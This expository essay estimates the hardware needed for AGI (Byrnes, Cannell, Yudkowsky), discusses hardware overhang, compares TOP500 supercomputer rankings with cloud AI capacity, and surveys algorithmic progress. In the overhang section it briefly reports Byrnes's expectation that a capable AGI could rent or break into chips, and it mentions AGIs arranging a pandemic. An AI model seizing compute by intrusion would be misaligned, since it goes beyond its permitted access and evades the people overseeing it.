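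Yudkowsky is nonetheless confident that a computer could match a human mind with less computation than a brain makes useful use of. Neurons are slow: a typical one can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip performs billions of steps one after another. It can imitate many slow processes by taking turns among them, but slow processes working side by side can't always imitate a fast one, because some calculations need the result of each step before the next can begin. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. (That counts for less here, since chips are also far above the minimum.)

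Chess is some evidence that the right design can far outperform biology. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. The neural network of a program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess player, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, whereas a honey bee has roughly a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

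Yudkowsky has also said that a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent mind for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human ingenuity might eventually get AGI onto a home computer from 1995. The 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world. He thought it might take people a hundred years, or a thousand, to get close to running AGI on the 1995 machine. These claims are about how little hardware an AI could run on after very long refinement, and whoever builds the first AGI won't have that long.

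### Byrnes's gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how a brain-like AI might work, made a more modest claim and defended it in much more detail. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

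His standard for "human-level" is demanding, since the system has to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. But he allows three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known, so his probabilities are about running a mature system. He could be right even if the first system needs far more hardware.

Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit and starts from Carlsmith's count. He prefers the lower figures for the number of synapses and their firing rate, which give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second. He allows one FLOP per spike, because one plausible account of what synapses do needs only simple logical operations. He then argues that a program need not imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which gives the same answer orders of magnitude more slowly. Byrnes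 guesses that a direct approach needs perhaps 100 times less computation, but admits that he doesn't justify the number. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that the RTX 4090 performs.

In December 2025 he added a second illustration, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, although rougher imitations had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The example supports the principle well but is poor support for any particular number, because people who imitate a console can find out which of its details affect the games, while nobody yet knows which details of a neuron affect thought.

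### Whether the memory would fit

A fast chip is no help if the AI's knowledge doesn't fit in the chip's memory or takes too long to read. Byrnes estimated, by comparison with GPT-3, that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes or less. He guessed that GPT-3 could shrink to about 100 gigabytes without losing much, and that it holds about 100 times as much factual and linguistic knowledge as any person, so a person's share would take up about 1 gigabyte. He reckoned that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores this knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read all 10 gigabytes 100 times each second.

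Spread across 100 trillion synapses, 10 gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes himself found this surprising. His explanation is that a synapse computes as well as stores, so the brain may need a thousand synapses to use one piece of information in a thousand different calculations. A commenter objected that the estimate is circular because it rests on the assumption that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires.

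In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He left his headline probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of that size. But the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding 100 gigabytes would take five cards, or else many slow transfers to and from the PC's main memory.

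The more serious objection comes from Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency. He thinks AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the demands on memory. He argues that a network can't be both compact and quick to run. The brain uses a very large network in which only a few connections are active at any time, and each synapse computes where its information is stored. A GPU keeps its memory separate from its arithmetic circuits and has to fetch every number it uses. One comment under Byrnes's post estimated that a network of 10¹⁴ connections would need to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, 100 times what an RTX 4090 can manage.

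Byrnes replied that if the brain's size made its thinking more efficient, it should get more thought out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does, but he estimated that it gets less. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the tenth of the cortex that handles language would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the equivalent, one forward and one backward pass, which would make it ten times as efficient. But the rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹² for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. The comparison between a thought and two passes through a language model is much too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful.

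Cannell was blunter in another discussion, where someone suggested that AGI would probably run on a laptop if people had the right knowledge. He answered that this was probably impossible, just as nobody could run the full Google search engine on a laptop. The other person conceded that it might as well be impossible, though perhaps not with the best possible code.

A search engine needs so many machines partly because it has to store an index of the web, however clever its program is. The comparison works if general intelligence also needs fast access to an enormous store of data, but not if 10 or even 100 gigabytes is enough. Even if Cannell is right, 1,000 GPUs is half a per cent of the chips Colossus had in March 2025, and many universities and start-ups could rent that many.

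### Would the first one be small?

Byrnes considered the objection that all this is irrelevant to the first AGI, because it will be so badly designed that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster. He thought this quite uncertain. People run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group might be the first to find a method that improves much faster with scale. It might then bring the method to human level on the machines it already had, without first adapting it for a giant data centre.

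This is possible, but the method would have to look good at small scale, unlike many of the past improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

He also argued that some dangers depend on the absolute level of ability, not just on the balance between large and small owners, even if bigger systems will always be smarter. If one or a few AGIs of von Neumann's ability could arrange a pandemic, a large company's smarter AGI would help only if the company used it to protect everybody else, which he doubted it would.

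In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) extended the argument to discovery and training. The post defends an old scenario in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that soon becomes far more capable than any human. His main evidence is again the cortex, which repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times. The same brain design, encoded in a fairly small genome, let humans learn farming, computing and rocketry, none of which it had evolved to do. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence for researchers to find. He thinks language models lack this core and, according to Shapira's summary in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, expects them to level off before they become truly dangerous.

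Byrnes expects that one consumer GPU will be roughly enough even to train the new kind of system. His earlier figures show what that would involve. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to:

20 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and one eight-thousandth of that used for Grok 4. But a single card that just matches the brain would need the full 20 years. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which would require about 500 cards at this rate, or fewer if 10¹⁴ is too high, as he believes. Either way, he concludes that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once they knew the method.

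Byrnes also expects that, once the new method first does something impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to surpass humans in nearly everything. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, puts the same step at millions of person-years for language models. Byrnes does not claim that reaching the first impressive result is easy. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and they still disagree about what each of its layers does.

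According to one reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, language models also have a simple core, and a 30-page guide could convey much of what matters about them. Yet they took many years of research and development. Simplicity makes a method easier to copy, but it is a weak reason to expect that the first group to find the method will need little hardware.

The record since 2020 has so far favoured steady growth over a sudden new idea. That year Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI would take. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report gave a 50% chance of such a system by 2052. Yudkowsky wrote his essay largely against her report. He expected a change of method to make her calculation obsolete and AI to arrive sooner.

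In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judged that Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast methods would improve. Yudkowsky was therefore right to expect AI sooner. But the kind of change he had in mind had not occurred by early 2026, and progress had come from larger data centres and many improvements to the existing approach.

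This makes one of Byrnes's side predictions look doubtful. He expected language models to remain an ordinary research aid, like a programmer's editing software, but they now do part of the research on AI. That doesn't refute Byrnes, who in 2025 thought AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

### Hardware overhang

If the missing idea is found late, many chips will already be in place when somebody works out how to run AGI on them. The hardware beyond what one copy needs at that point is called a hardware overhang, or compute overhang. Suppose that the leading machine can run exactly one copy today and that the capacity of leading machines grows 2.5-fold a year. If the program is finished in ten years instead of today, the leading machine will be able to run about 9,500 copies immediately, instead of one.

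Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear when hardware is already cheap, so many copies can work at once, including on better AI. Some people have concluded that it would be safer to build AGI early, before more chips accumulate. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because of "less of a compute overhang". Byrnes thinks it is too late for that, because if a gaming PC is enough for AGI, the surplus of computing power is already enormous. In 2025 he expected there would be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs almost as soon as the first one existed.

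The size of the surplus depends entirely on which brain estimate is used. The Colossus of March 2025, with a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, could run two million AGIs by Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only two, or possibly not even one, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate.

Cannell's account also leads to an overhang, but for a different reason. Once a GPU has fetched a number from memory, it can use that number in the calculations of many copies of a network in almost no extra time. So the 1,000 GPUs needed for a single brain-sized network could run about 1,000 copies of it at the same time. On this view, an AGI wouldn't fit on a small machine, and anybody with enough hardware to run one could run a large team of them.

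Most of the surplus would belong to the hyperscalers, so a small group that found the method would still have few chips of its own to run it on. But Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AGI to find plenty of chips it could rent cheaply or break into.

### The cost of running a workforce

Hardware looks far more important if the question is whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work by 2043 for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this only 0.4% likely. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps, of which the least likely, at 16%, was getting the cost below $25 an hour.

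They acknowledged that they were unsure how much computing an AGI needs. They gave an 80% chance that the figure is within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate in either direction, a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The low end is ten H100s at peak speed and the high end is ten billion. They also judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. If an AGI needs as much computing as they think a brain does, better chips alone would still leave it about a thousand times too expensive, and the remaining improvement would have to come from better ideas.

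They then considered how many chips the world would have to make. If the needs are small, they wrote, about 100,000 silicon wafers would be enough, and manufacturing would be easy. If the needs are large, it might take a billion, which would be nearly impossible. Wafers are the discs on which chips are made, and each has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the range is from about 6 million such chips to 60 billion.

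Even the low figure is 30 times the number of chips Colossus had in March 2025, but it is an estimate of what replacing most of the world's workers would take, not of the minimum for a single system. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that somebody might build a superhuman AGI before 2043 that is too expensive for ordinary work. They also point out that cost is no obstacle to a task that needs doing only once, such as designing a weapon.

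## Two ways to judge a country's computing strength: supercomputer rankings and cloud capacity

If powerful AI needs a lot of hardware, or if running more copies of it brings more power, governments will want to know how much hardware their country has. The traditional measure is the TOP500, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993. Most of the machines on it belong to laboratories, universities and companies that use them for scientific and engineering simulation. The list omits most of the cloud companies' machines, so a country's position can look very different when those are counted.

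### How the TOP500 works

To enter a machine in the TOP500 list, its owner or manufacturer runs the Linpack benchmark and sends in the result, so machines whose owners aren't interested are generally missing. The results go to Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee who introduced the benchmark and helps compile the list. Under TOP500's published rules, the editors check submissions by contacting a random sample of sites. They also exclude machines that were built mainly to rank highly or that can't handle a range of scientific problems.

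Each entry on the list is a single machine. The Italian energy company Eni, for example, has two in the top ten, which are ranked separately. A country that puts its money into one giant computer can therefore rank above a country that spends more on several. Something like this happened in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator took first place and many Americans feared that the United States had lost its lead. According to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022), Japan had invested about $500 million in the Earth Simulator, while the United States had invested more but spread it over several machines and years.

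To solve two linear equations with two unknowns, a pupil can use one equation to eliminate an unknown from the other. Linpack does the same with millions of equations. In matrix form the problem is:

A x = b

Here A is a table of n × n known numbers, b is a column of n known numbers and x holds the n unknowns. The table is dense, meaning hardly any of its entries are zero. The program fills it with random numbers and eliminates one unknown after another, swapping rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers. This takes about ⅔ × n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time in seconds.

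The operator chooses n. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a table that fills about 80% of the machine's memory is usually a good choice. With n = 20 million, for example, the table has 4 × 10¹⁴ entries of 8 bytes each and takes up 3.2 million gigabytes. Solving the equations takes about 5.3 × 10²¹ operations, which would take the fastest machine on the 2026 lists about 40 minutes.

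The rules forbid several shortcuts. A program may not use Strassen's method, which multiplies tables of numbers with fewer operations, because the score would then include operations the machine hadn't done. All the arithmetic has to be at 64-bit precision. The program can't find a rough answer with shorter numbers and then correct it, and it can't imitate 64-bit arithmetic with whole-number operations. These two restrictions put AI chips at a large disadvantage, because the chips are much faster with short numbers.

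Linpack became the standard more or less by accident. It first appeared in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual, to help users estimate how long their own problems would take on 23 common computers. TOP500 defends the choice on mostly practical grounds. Almost any machine can run Linpack, and it has worked on machines whose speeds span 12 orders of magnitude. It is also a first test of reliability, since many new machines have been too unstable to finish it. A single number encourages manufacturers and countries to compete, which keeps people interested in the list. TOP500 also complains that politicians tend to treat a machine's rank as valid for every use, although it only reflects how fast the machine solves linear equations.

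Linpack shows a machine at its best. To solve n equations, it performs about n³ operations on only n² numbers, so the machine can use each number many times once it has fetched it from memory. Many scientific programs do much less arithmetic with each number they fetch. In a weather model, for example, each patch of air directly affects only its neighbours, so almost all the entries in the table of equations are zero, which leaves little arithmetic to do with each number. Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023), in *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, write that memory speed limits most supercomputer programs.

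Two other benchmarks partly make up for this. HPCG solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so its scores depend much more on how fast a machine moves data. Its rules also require 64-bit precision throughout. HPL-MxP (the "MxP" stands for mixed precision) uses the same dense problem as Linpack but lets a machine solve it roughly with shorter numbers and then correct the answer, so machines with the kind of circuits that AI uses score higher.

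The order of the leading machines depends on the benchmark, as these results from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) show:

| Machine | Country | Linpack (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 22.00 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 17.41 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 | 14.05 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 5.61 |

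LineShine reaches 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack but less than 1% on HPCG. Japan's Fugaku ranks only ninth on Linpack but third on HPCG, with 16 petaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s).

### The dispute of 2010

In November 2010 a Chinese machine led the TOP500 supercomputer ranking for the first time. Tianhe-1A reached 2.5 petaflop/s, against 1.75 for the American Jaguar (Thibodeau, 2010, *How China may spur U.S. supercomputing*, Computerworld). Another Chinese machine came third. President Obama mentioned the news twice within days, in a speech and at a press conference, to illustrate his worries about American competitiveness. The United States still had 280 of the 500 machines and five of the top ten, according to IT World Canada's *Supercomputing ‘arms race’ could prove costly*.

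Obama's science advisers thought the ranking was a poor guide. In December the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on federal computing research. The council agreed that falling far behind on benchmarks of practical importance would be unwise, but thought that "a single-minded focus on maintaining clear superiority in terms of flops count" was probably not in the national interest.

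One reason was cost. At a briefing described in the Computing Research Association's *White House Offers Strong Show of Support for PCAST IT R&D Findings*, council member David Shaw and Ed Lazowska, who helped lead the work on the report, said that first place is exceptionally expensive and doesn't guarantee a useful machine. Shaw also feared that buying machines would crowd out research. The council thought that funding basic research might lead to a new kind of supercomputer and let the United States leapfrog its rivals, while competing for rank would mostly produce larger versions of the existing kind.

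In a passage reprinted by the trade news site insideHPC, the council argued that no small set of numbers could adequately measure the country's computing strength any more, though it expected policymakers to want to replace the TOP500 with one, two or three other fixed measures. It gave two reasons. The country used high-performance computers for too many different tasks, and the part of a computer that limits a program's performance kept changing because the parts improve at different rates.

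Shaw, for example, led the design of Anton, a computer with circuits specially made to simulate the movement of molecules. Matsuoka and colleagues consider this sort of customised machine the best approach to such problems. But machines like Anton don't count towards a country's standing on the TOP500, because the list is limited to machines that can solve a range of scientific problems.

Two experts supported the council. Gropp (2011), who had helped draft its report, objected in *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report* that Linpack tests the speed of arithmetic and neglects how fast data moves within the machine, which is often more important. Dongarra also agreed with the report, and said that Linpack is only one number that measures one aspect of a system. He had helped develop an alternative made up of seven tests, but it never attracted nearly as much public attention.

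Ezell and Atkinson (2016) made the opposing case in *The Vital Importance of High-Performance Computing to U.S. Competitiveness*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. They argued that leadership in supercomputing was indispensable to industry, science and national security. In their view, a machine ten times as fast makes new kinds of work possible, as well as speeding up the old work. Goodyear, for example, used to start a new tyre by building a prototype and testing it on the road. It now tests virtual designs on a supercomputer first, so the physical prototype is much closer to the final product. Governments use supercomputers for cryptography and for designing nuclear weapons.

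ITIF thought the American lead was shrinking. The United States had 199 machines on the list, its lowest number since 1993, according to insideHPC's *US At Risk of Falling Behind in Supercomputing* (2016). Ezell and Atkinson wanted Congress to fund the National Strategic Computing Initiative, which Obama had created the year before to keep the United States in the lead.

Ezell and Atkinson disagreed with PCAST less than it might seem. They didn't think speed was enough, and wrote that real leadership combines very fast machines with efficient designs that programmers can use well. Their case for using supercomputers is strong, but their use of the list as a warning sign is weaker, because the list always has 500 places. If China adds 50 machines that qualify, 50 others drop off, and the United States can lose places while its total computing power grows. American internet companies were also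 building data centres throughout this period, and very little of that hardware appeared on the list.

### The machines that stay off the list

Dongarra, a co-author of the TOP500, went much further in 2022. With Daniel Reed and Dennis Gannon, he wrote that the cloud companies' worldwide networks of machines, which the list leaves out, "dwarf" the systems scientists use.

Their argument is mainly about money. The first three American exascale supercomputers (those that reach at least one exaflop/s) cost about $600 million each, and the seven-year programme that prepared technology and software for them was to cost another $1.8 billion. Together that is $3.6 billion, or about half a billion a year. Each large cloud company was spending billions every year, and at several of them the cloud business was growing by 50% annually. Cloud companies also earn money from their machines, which they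 can use to buy more, whereas a national laboratory has to ask the government for new money each time.

This has given cloud companies more influence over chip design. Chipmakers used to treat a large supercomputer as a showcase for their newest technology. By 2022 the cloud companies were buying a large share of Intel's and AMD's processors, and Reed and colleagues compared Amazon's bargaining position with chipmakers to Walmart's with its suppliers. Google and Amazon also designed their own chips. Talented engineers had moved to these companies, partly for the money and partly because they could test ideas there at a scale no university could afford. If this is right, even a country that needs computing only for scientific simulation depends on what cloud companies want from the chip industry.

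Reed and colleagues also suggest why cloud companies do little to compete in supercomputing. Businesses look for the investment that earns the most, which is rarely one made for prestige. The same reasoning applies to running Linpack, which occupies a whole cluster that could be training a model or serving customers.

Microsoft is an exception. Its Eagle system, part of the Azure cloud, combines Intel processors with Nvidia H100s and ranked seventh in 2026 with 561.2 petaflop/s. So a cloud company's machine can do well on Linpack if the company enters it. Nvidia specifies a 64-bit peak of about 0.067 petaflop/s for the H100, so Eagle's score requires at least 8,400 of them, a small fraction of the 200,000 chips in Colossus.

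The 2022 paper's weak point is that it doesn't quantify "dwarf". Spending and stock-market value measure a company's wealth, but much of its money goes into storage, cables and ordinary servers, which don't make a supercomputer. The large AI clusters built since then are a fairer comparison. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supercomputers*, estimated that in May 2025 El Capitan, then first on the TOP500, had less than a quarter of the AI performance of Colossus, which wasn't on the list.

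Colossus would probably have beaten El Capitan on Linpack too. If all its chips matched the H100, their combined 64-bit peak was about 13 exaflop/s. Even at half that speed, it would have scored more than three times as high. This is only a calculation, though, and some new machines can't complete a Linpack run.

### LineShine and the lists of 2026

In June 2026, LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, became the first Chinese system to lead the supercomputer rankings since 2017. It was also the first machine on the list to pass two exaflop/s, reaching 2.198 exaflop/s. It uses only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers, while the other four exascale machines use GPUs or similar accelerators.

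The ranking had understated China's supercomputing for several years before LineShine topped it, so the result doesn't show that China had only just caught up. China stopped submitting its machines in 2023, after years of American export controls on chips, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale-class machines that weren't on the list. A large American centre at the University of Illinois also refuses to take part, according to The Next Platform (2025). LineShine's sudden appearance at the top had a lot to do with the decision to submit it. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish to have the machine recognised, not by its rank.

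Experts interviewed by Reuters thought China wanted credit for its chips. LineShine has 13,789,440 processor cores, with 304 on each chip, which makes 45,360 chips. Its theoretical peak works out to about 6.0 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per chip at 64 bits, which is impressive for a CPU and close to the H100's 6.7 × 10¹³.

LineShine looks less impressive for AI. The HPL-MxP benchmark allows computers to use shorter numbers, which makes LineShine only 3.6 times as fast but El Capitan 9.2 times as fast. LineShine came fourth on that benchmark, with less than half of El Capitan's score. It also draws 42 megawatts, compared with El Capitan's 30. Reuters reports that it contains no advanced AI chips, probably because export controls still cover the tools needed to make them.

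Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the hyperscalers submitted their systems. Reuters gives no calculation, but by a rough estimate, about 55,000 H100s running at 60% of peak would match LineShine on Linpack. Colossus had more than three times that many chips in early 2025, and several other companies were building clusters of similar size.

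But the newest AI clusters might do badly in the supercomputer rankings. Some recent AI chips have far fewer 64-bit circuits, to make room for more low-precision ones. By Nvidia's specifications, the B300, released in 2025, has only about a fiftieth of the H100's 64-bit speed. Even 200,000 B300s would peak at about 0.25 exaflop/s, far behind LineShine, and the rules forbid using other circuits to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. Goodrich's judgement is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about AI. About 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation do as many useful operations per second as LineShine did on HPL-MxP, and by 2026 many clusters were larger than that.

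The top ten didn't change in the next edition, on 16 November 2026. TOP500 (2026) reported that the whole list had only 27 new machines, by far the fewest ever. At the time, purchases of computing hardware were the largest in history, and nearly all of that hardware went to AI data centres.

A machine needed a speed of 2.857 petaflop/s to enter the November TOP500 list of supercomputers. About 70 Nvidia H100 chips running at 60% of their peak speed would reach that. Cloud companies own hundreds of thousands of H100s, so they could fill most of the 500 places if they chose to.

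### Adding up the list and the AI chips

All 500 machines on the November list together reach 19.57 exaflop/s on Linpack, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The same article cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips now amount to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, most of which belong to five American companies. One can convert this to operations per second with the H100's peak speed at either precision:

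At 16 bits: 15 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 15,000 exaflop/s

At 64 bits: 15 × 10⁶ × 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 1,000 exaflop/s

On these figures, the world's AI chips have either about 770 times or about 51 times the capacity of the whole TOP500, but neither ratio is a fair comparison.

The ratio of 770 compares the AI chips' theoretical peak speed with short numbers to the speed the listed machines achieved with long ones. The listed machines are faster with short numbers too. If they all gained as much as El Capitan does on HPL-MxP, their total would rise to about 180 exaflop/s. AI chips at 40% utilisation would do about 6,000 exaflop/s of useful work, 33 times as much. If the listed machines gained only as much as LineShine, the ratio would be about 85. That higher ratio may be more accurate, because 209 of the 500 machines have no accelerators. But solving equations in mixed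 precision isn't the same work as training a neural network, so we can say only that the AI chips are probably several dozen times as fast.

The ratio of 51 uses 64-bit speeds on both sides, but it is worse in one respect because it treats every H100-equivalent as having an H100's 64-bit speed. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so a B300 counts as more than two H100s, although its 64-bit speed is only a fiftieth of one H100's. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks, not for 64-bit simulation. The real 64-bit capacity of the world's AI chips must therefore be well below 1,000 exaflop/s, and how far below depends on how many are H100s or similar chips.

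Both ratios have other faults. The list leaves out machines whose owners did not submit them, in China and elsewhere. Eagle and other listed machines contain Nvidia AI chips, so some hardware is probably counted on both sides of the comparison. A total in H100-equivalents ignores memory and the connections between chips, and is the kind of single fixed number that PCAST warned against in 2010.

Growth rates are a better guide because they avoid most of the problems with units. The total speed of the TOP500 rose by 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, or about 9% a year. Epoch AI estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that the AI capacity companies add each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The gap between the TOP500 and these companies' AI capacity is therefore widening very quickly, whatever its size today.

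### What a high rank is still good for

Scientists want 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up in a simulation. To simulate the atmosphere or an exploding warhead, a computer works out each moment from the one before, over a huge number of steps. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, while a number in the most common 16-bit format has only about three. That format can represent 2,048 but not 2,049, so a program that adds 1 to 2,048 gets 2,048 again. Training a neural network usually works well with less precise arithmetic because the process is already noisy.

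AI may take over some of this work. Matsuoka and colleagues note that neural networks have apparently outdone the best conventional models at some weather forecasts. But they also describe simulations that need guaranteed accuracy, which only specialised numerical methods can give. The American government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, and chips with almost no 64-bit circuits would be a poor replacement. The TOP500 is a much better guide to whether a government can do such work than a count of AI chips, and HPCG is often better still. LineShine's first place does not just reflect the choice of Linpack as the test, since it also leads El Capitan by 26% on HPCG.

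The rankings also rest on better evidence. Every machine on the list has run the same problem under public rules, whereas estimates of AI capacity rely on specified peak speeds and often on inferred numbers of chips. The database by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. This uncertainty hardly matters when one side is several dozen times larger, but it matters a lot when two countries or companies are close together. A list of measured results would be very useful for those close comparisons if they all submitted their machines.

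A high ranking can also show that a country's engineers are good at designing chips and the network that connects them. Reed and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American export controls strengthened China's determination to develop its own technology, and LineShine's processors and network are Chinese designs. Goodrich thinks China hopes people will overlook the details and conclude that export controls don't work. He is right that we can learn little about AI chips from the machine, but it is a real achievement in 64-bit computing.

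A country can also design a good chip without being able to make millions of them. LineShine took first place with 45,360 processors. Even if each were as good for AI as an H100, which it clearly isn't, they would add only 0.3% to the world's AI capacity.

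## How fast the hardware needed for a given ability falls

A count of chips shows how much computing a company or a country has, but not how much it needs to reach a given ability. The amount needed falls as researchers find better methods. The owner of a giant data centre may stay ahead for many years if that amount falls slowly, but perhaps only for months if it falls quickly.

### From a thousand machines to three

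An early example from Google is *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), in which Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn to recognise faces from unlabelled pictures. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. One artificial neuron could then tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

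Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment at Stanford in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). (COTS HPC means "commercial off-the-shelf high-performance computing".) They could train a network with a billion connections in a couple of days on three machines, each with four Nvidia gaming cards. In a network with 1.8 billion connections, the best neuron for faces reached 88.2% on a similar test.

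The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), citing Wired, put the cost at about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for Stanford's. The Register linked the $20,000 to a larger Stanford cluster of 16 machines, but that cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at their launch price, so the figure fits the three-machine version better.

Google's cluster probably had plenty of computing power. If each core could do 10¹⁰ operations per second, the cluster's peak was 1.6 × 10¹⁴, against about 1.2 × 10¹³ for the twelve gaming cards. Most of Google's capacity must have been wasted, and Coates and colleagues put much of their work into avoiding such waste. A gaming card could process a training image in milliseconds, but sending a gigabyte of results to another machine over ordinary network cables took at least eight seconds, so they used a much faster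 network. They also rearranged the connections so that groups of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This let the cards do one large multiplication instead of many scattered ones, and raised their speed from about 300 billion operations per second to between 700 and 900 billion.

The cost therefore fell fiftyfold within about two years with almost no new ideas about learning. This example overstates how fast costs typically fall, though, because the first attempt was so inefficient that it was unusually easy to improve on.

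Coates and colleagues had made large networks cheap to train before anyone knew how to use them. When they then used all 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion connections, it was slightly less accurate than the small one, scoring 86.5% on faces and 69.4% on cats, down from 73.0% on cats for the small network.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, a team at OpenAI retrained later networks until each matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The team found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

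Language models are harder, since few of the old ones took the tests that people use now, and almost nobody trained an old design on a modern budget. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected over 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict standard texts, then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

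L = A ÷ (N × e^(a × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × t))^β

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues without its floor. It adds t, the time in years, and the constants a and b, which describe how fast methods improve. If a were 0.7, a model would do as well as one from the previous year with twice as many parameters.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from about fivefold to 1.8-fold a year. At the central estimate, better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. The compute used in the largest runs grew about a millionfold over the same period, so hardware and spending still contributed more.

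Nobody has observed the 22,000-fold gain directly, and the fit used to estimate it could be biased in a way that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. If the laboratories with the most compute in a given year also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimate progress. If laboratories with little compute have better methods because they have to use it sparingly, the fit will overestimate progress. Ho and colleagues also left out everything that happens after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning. They warned that they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

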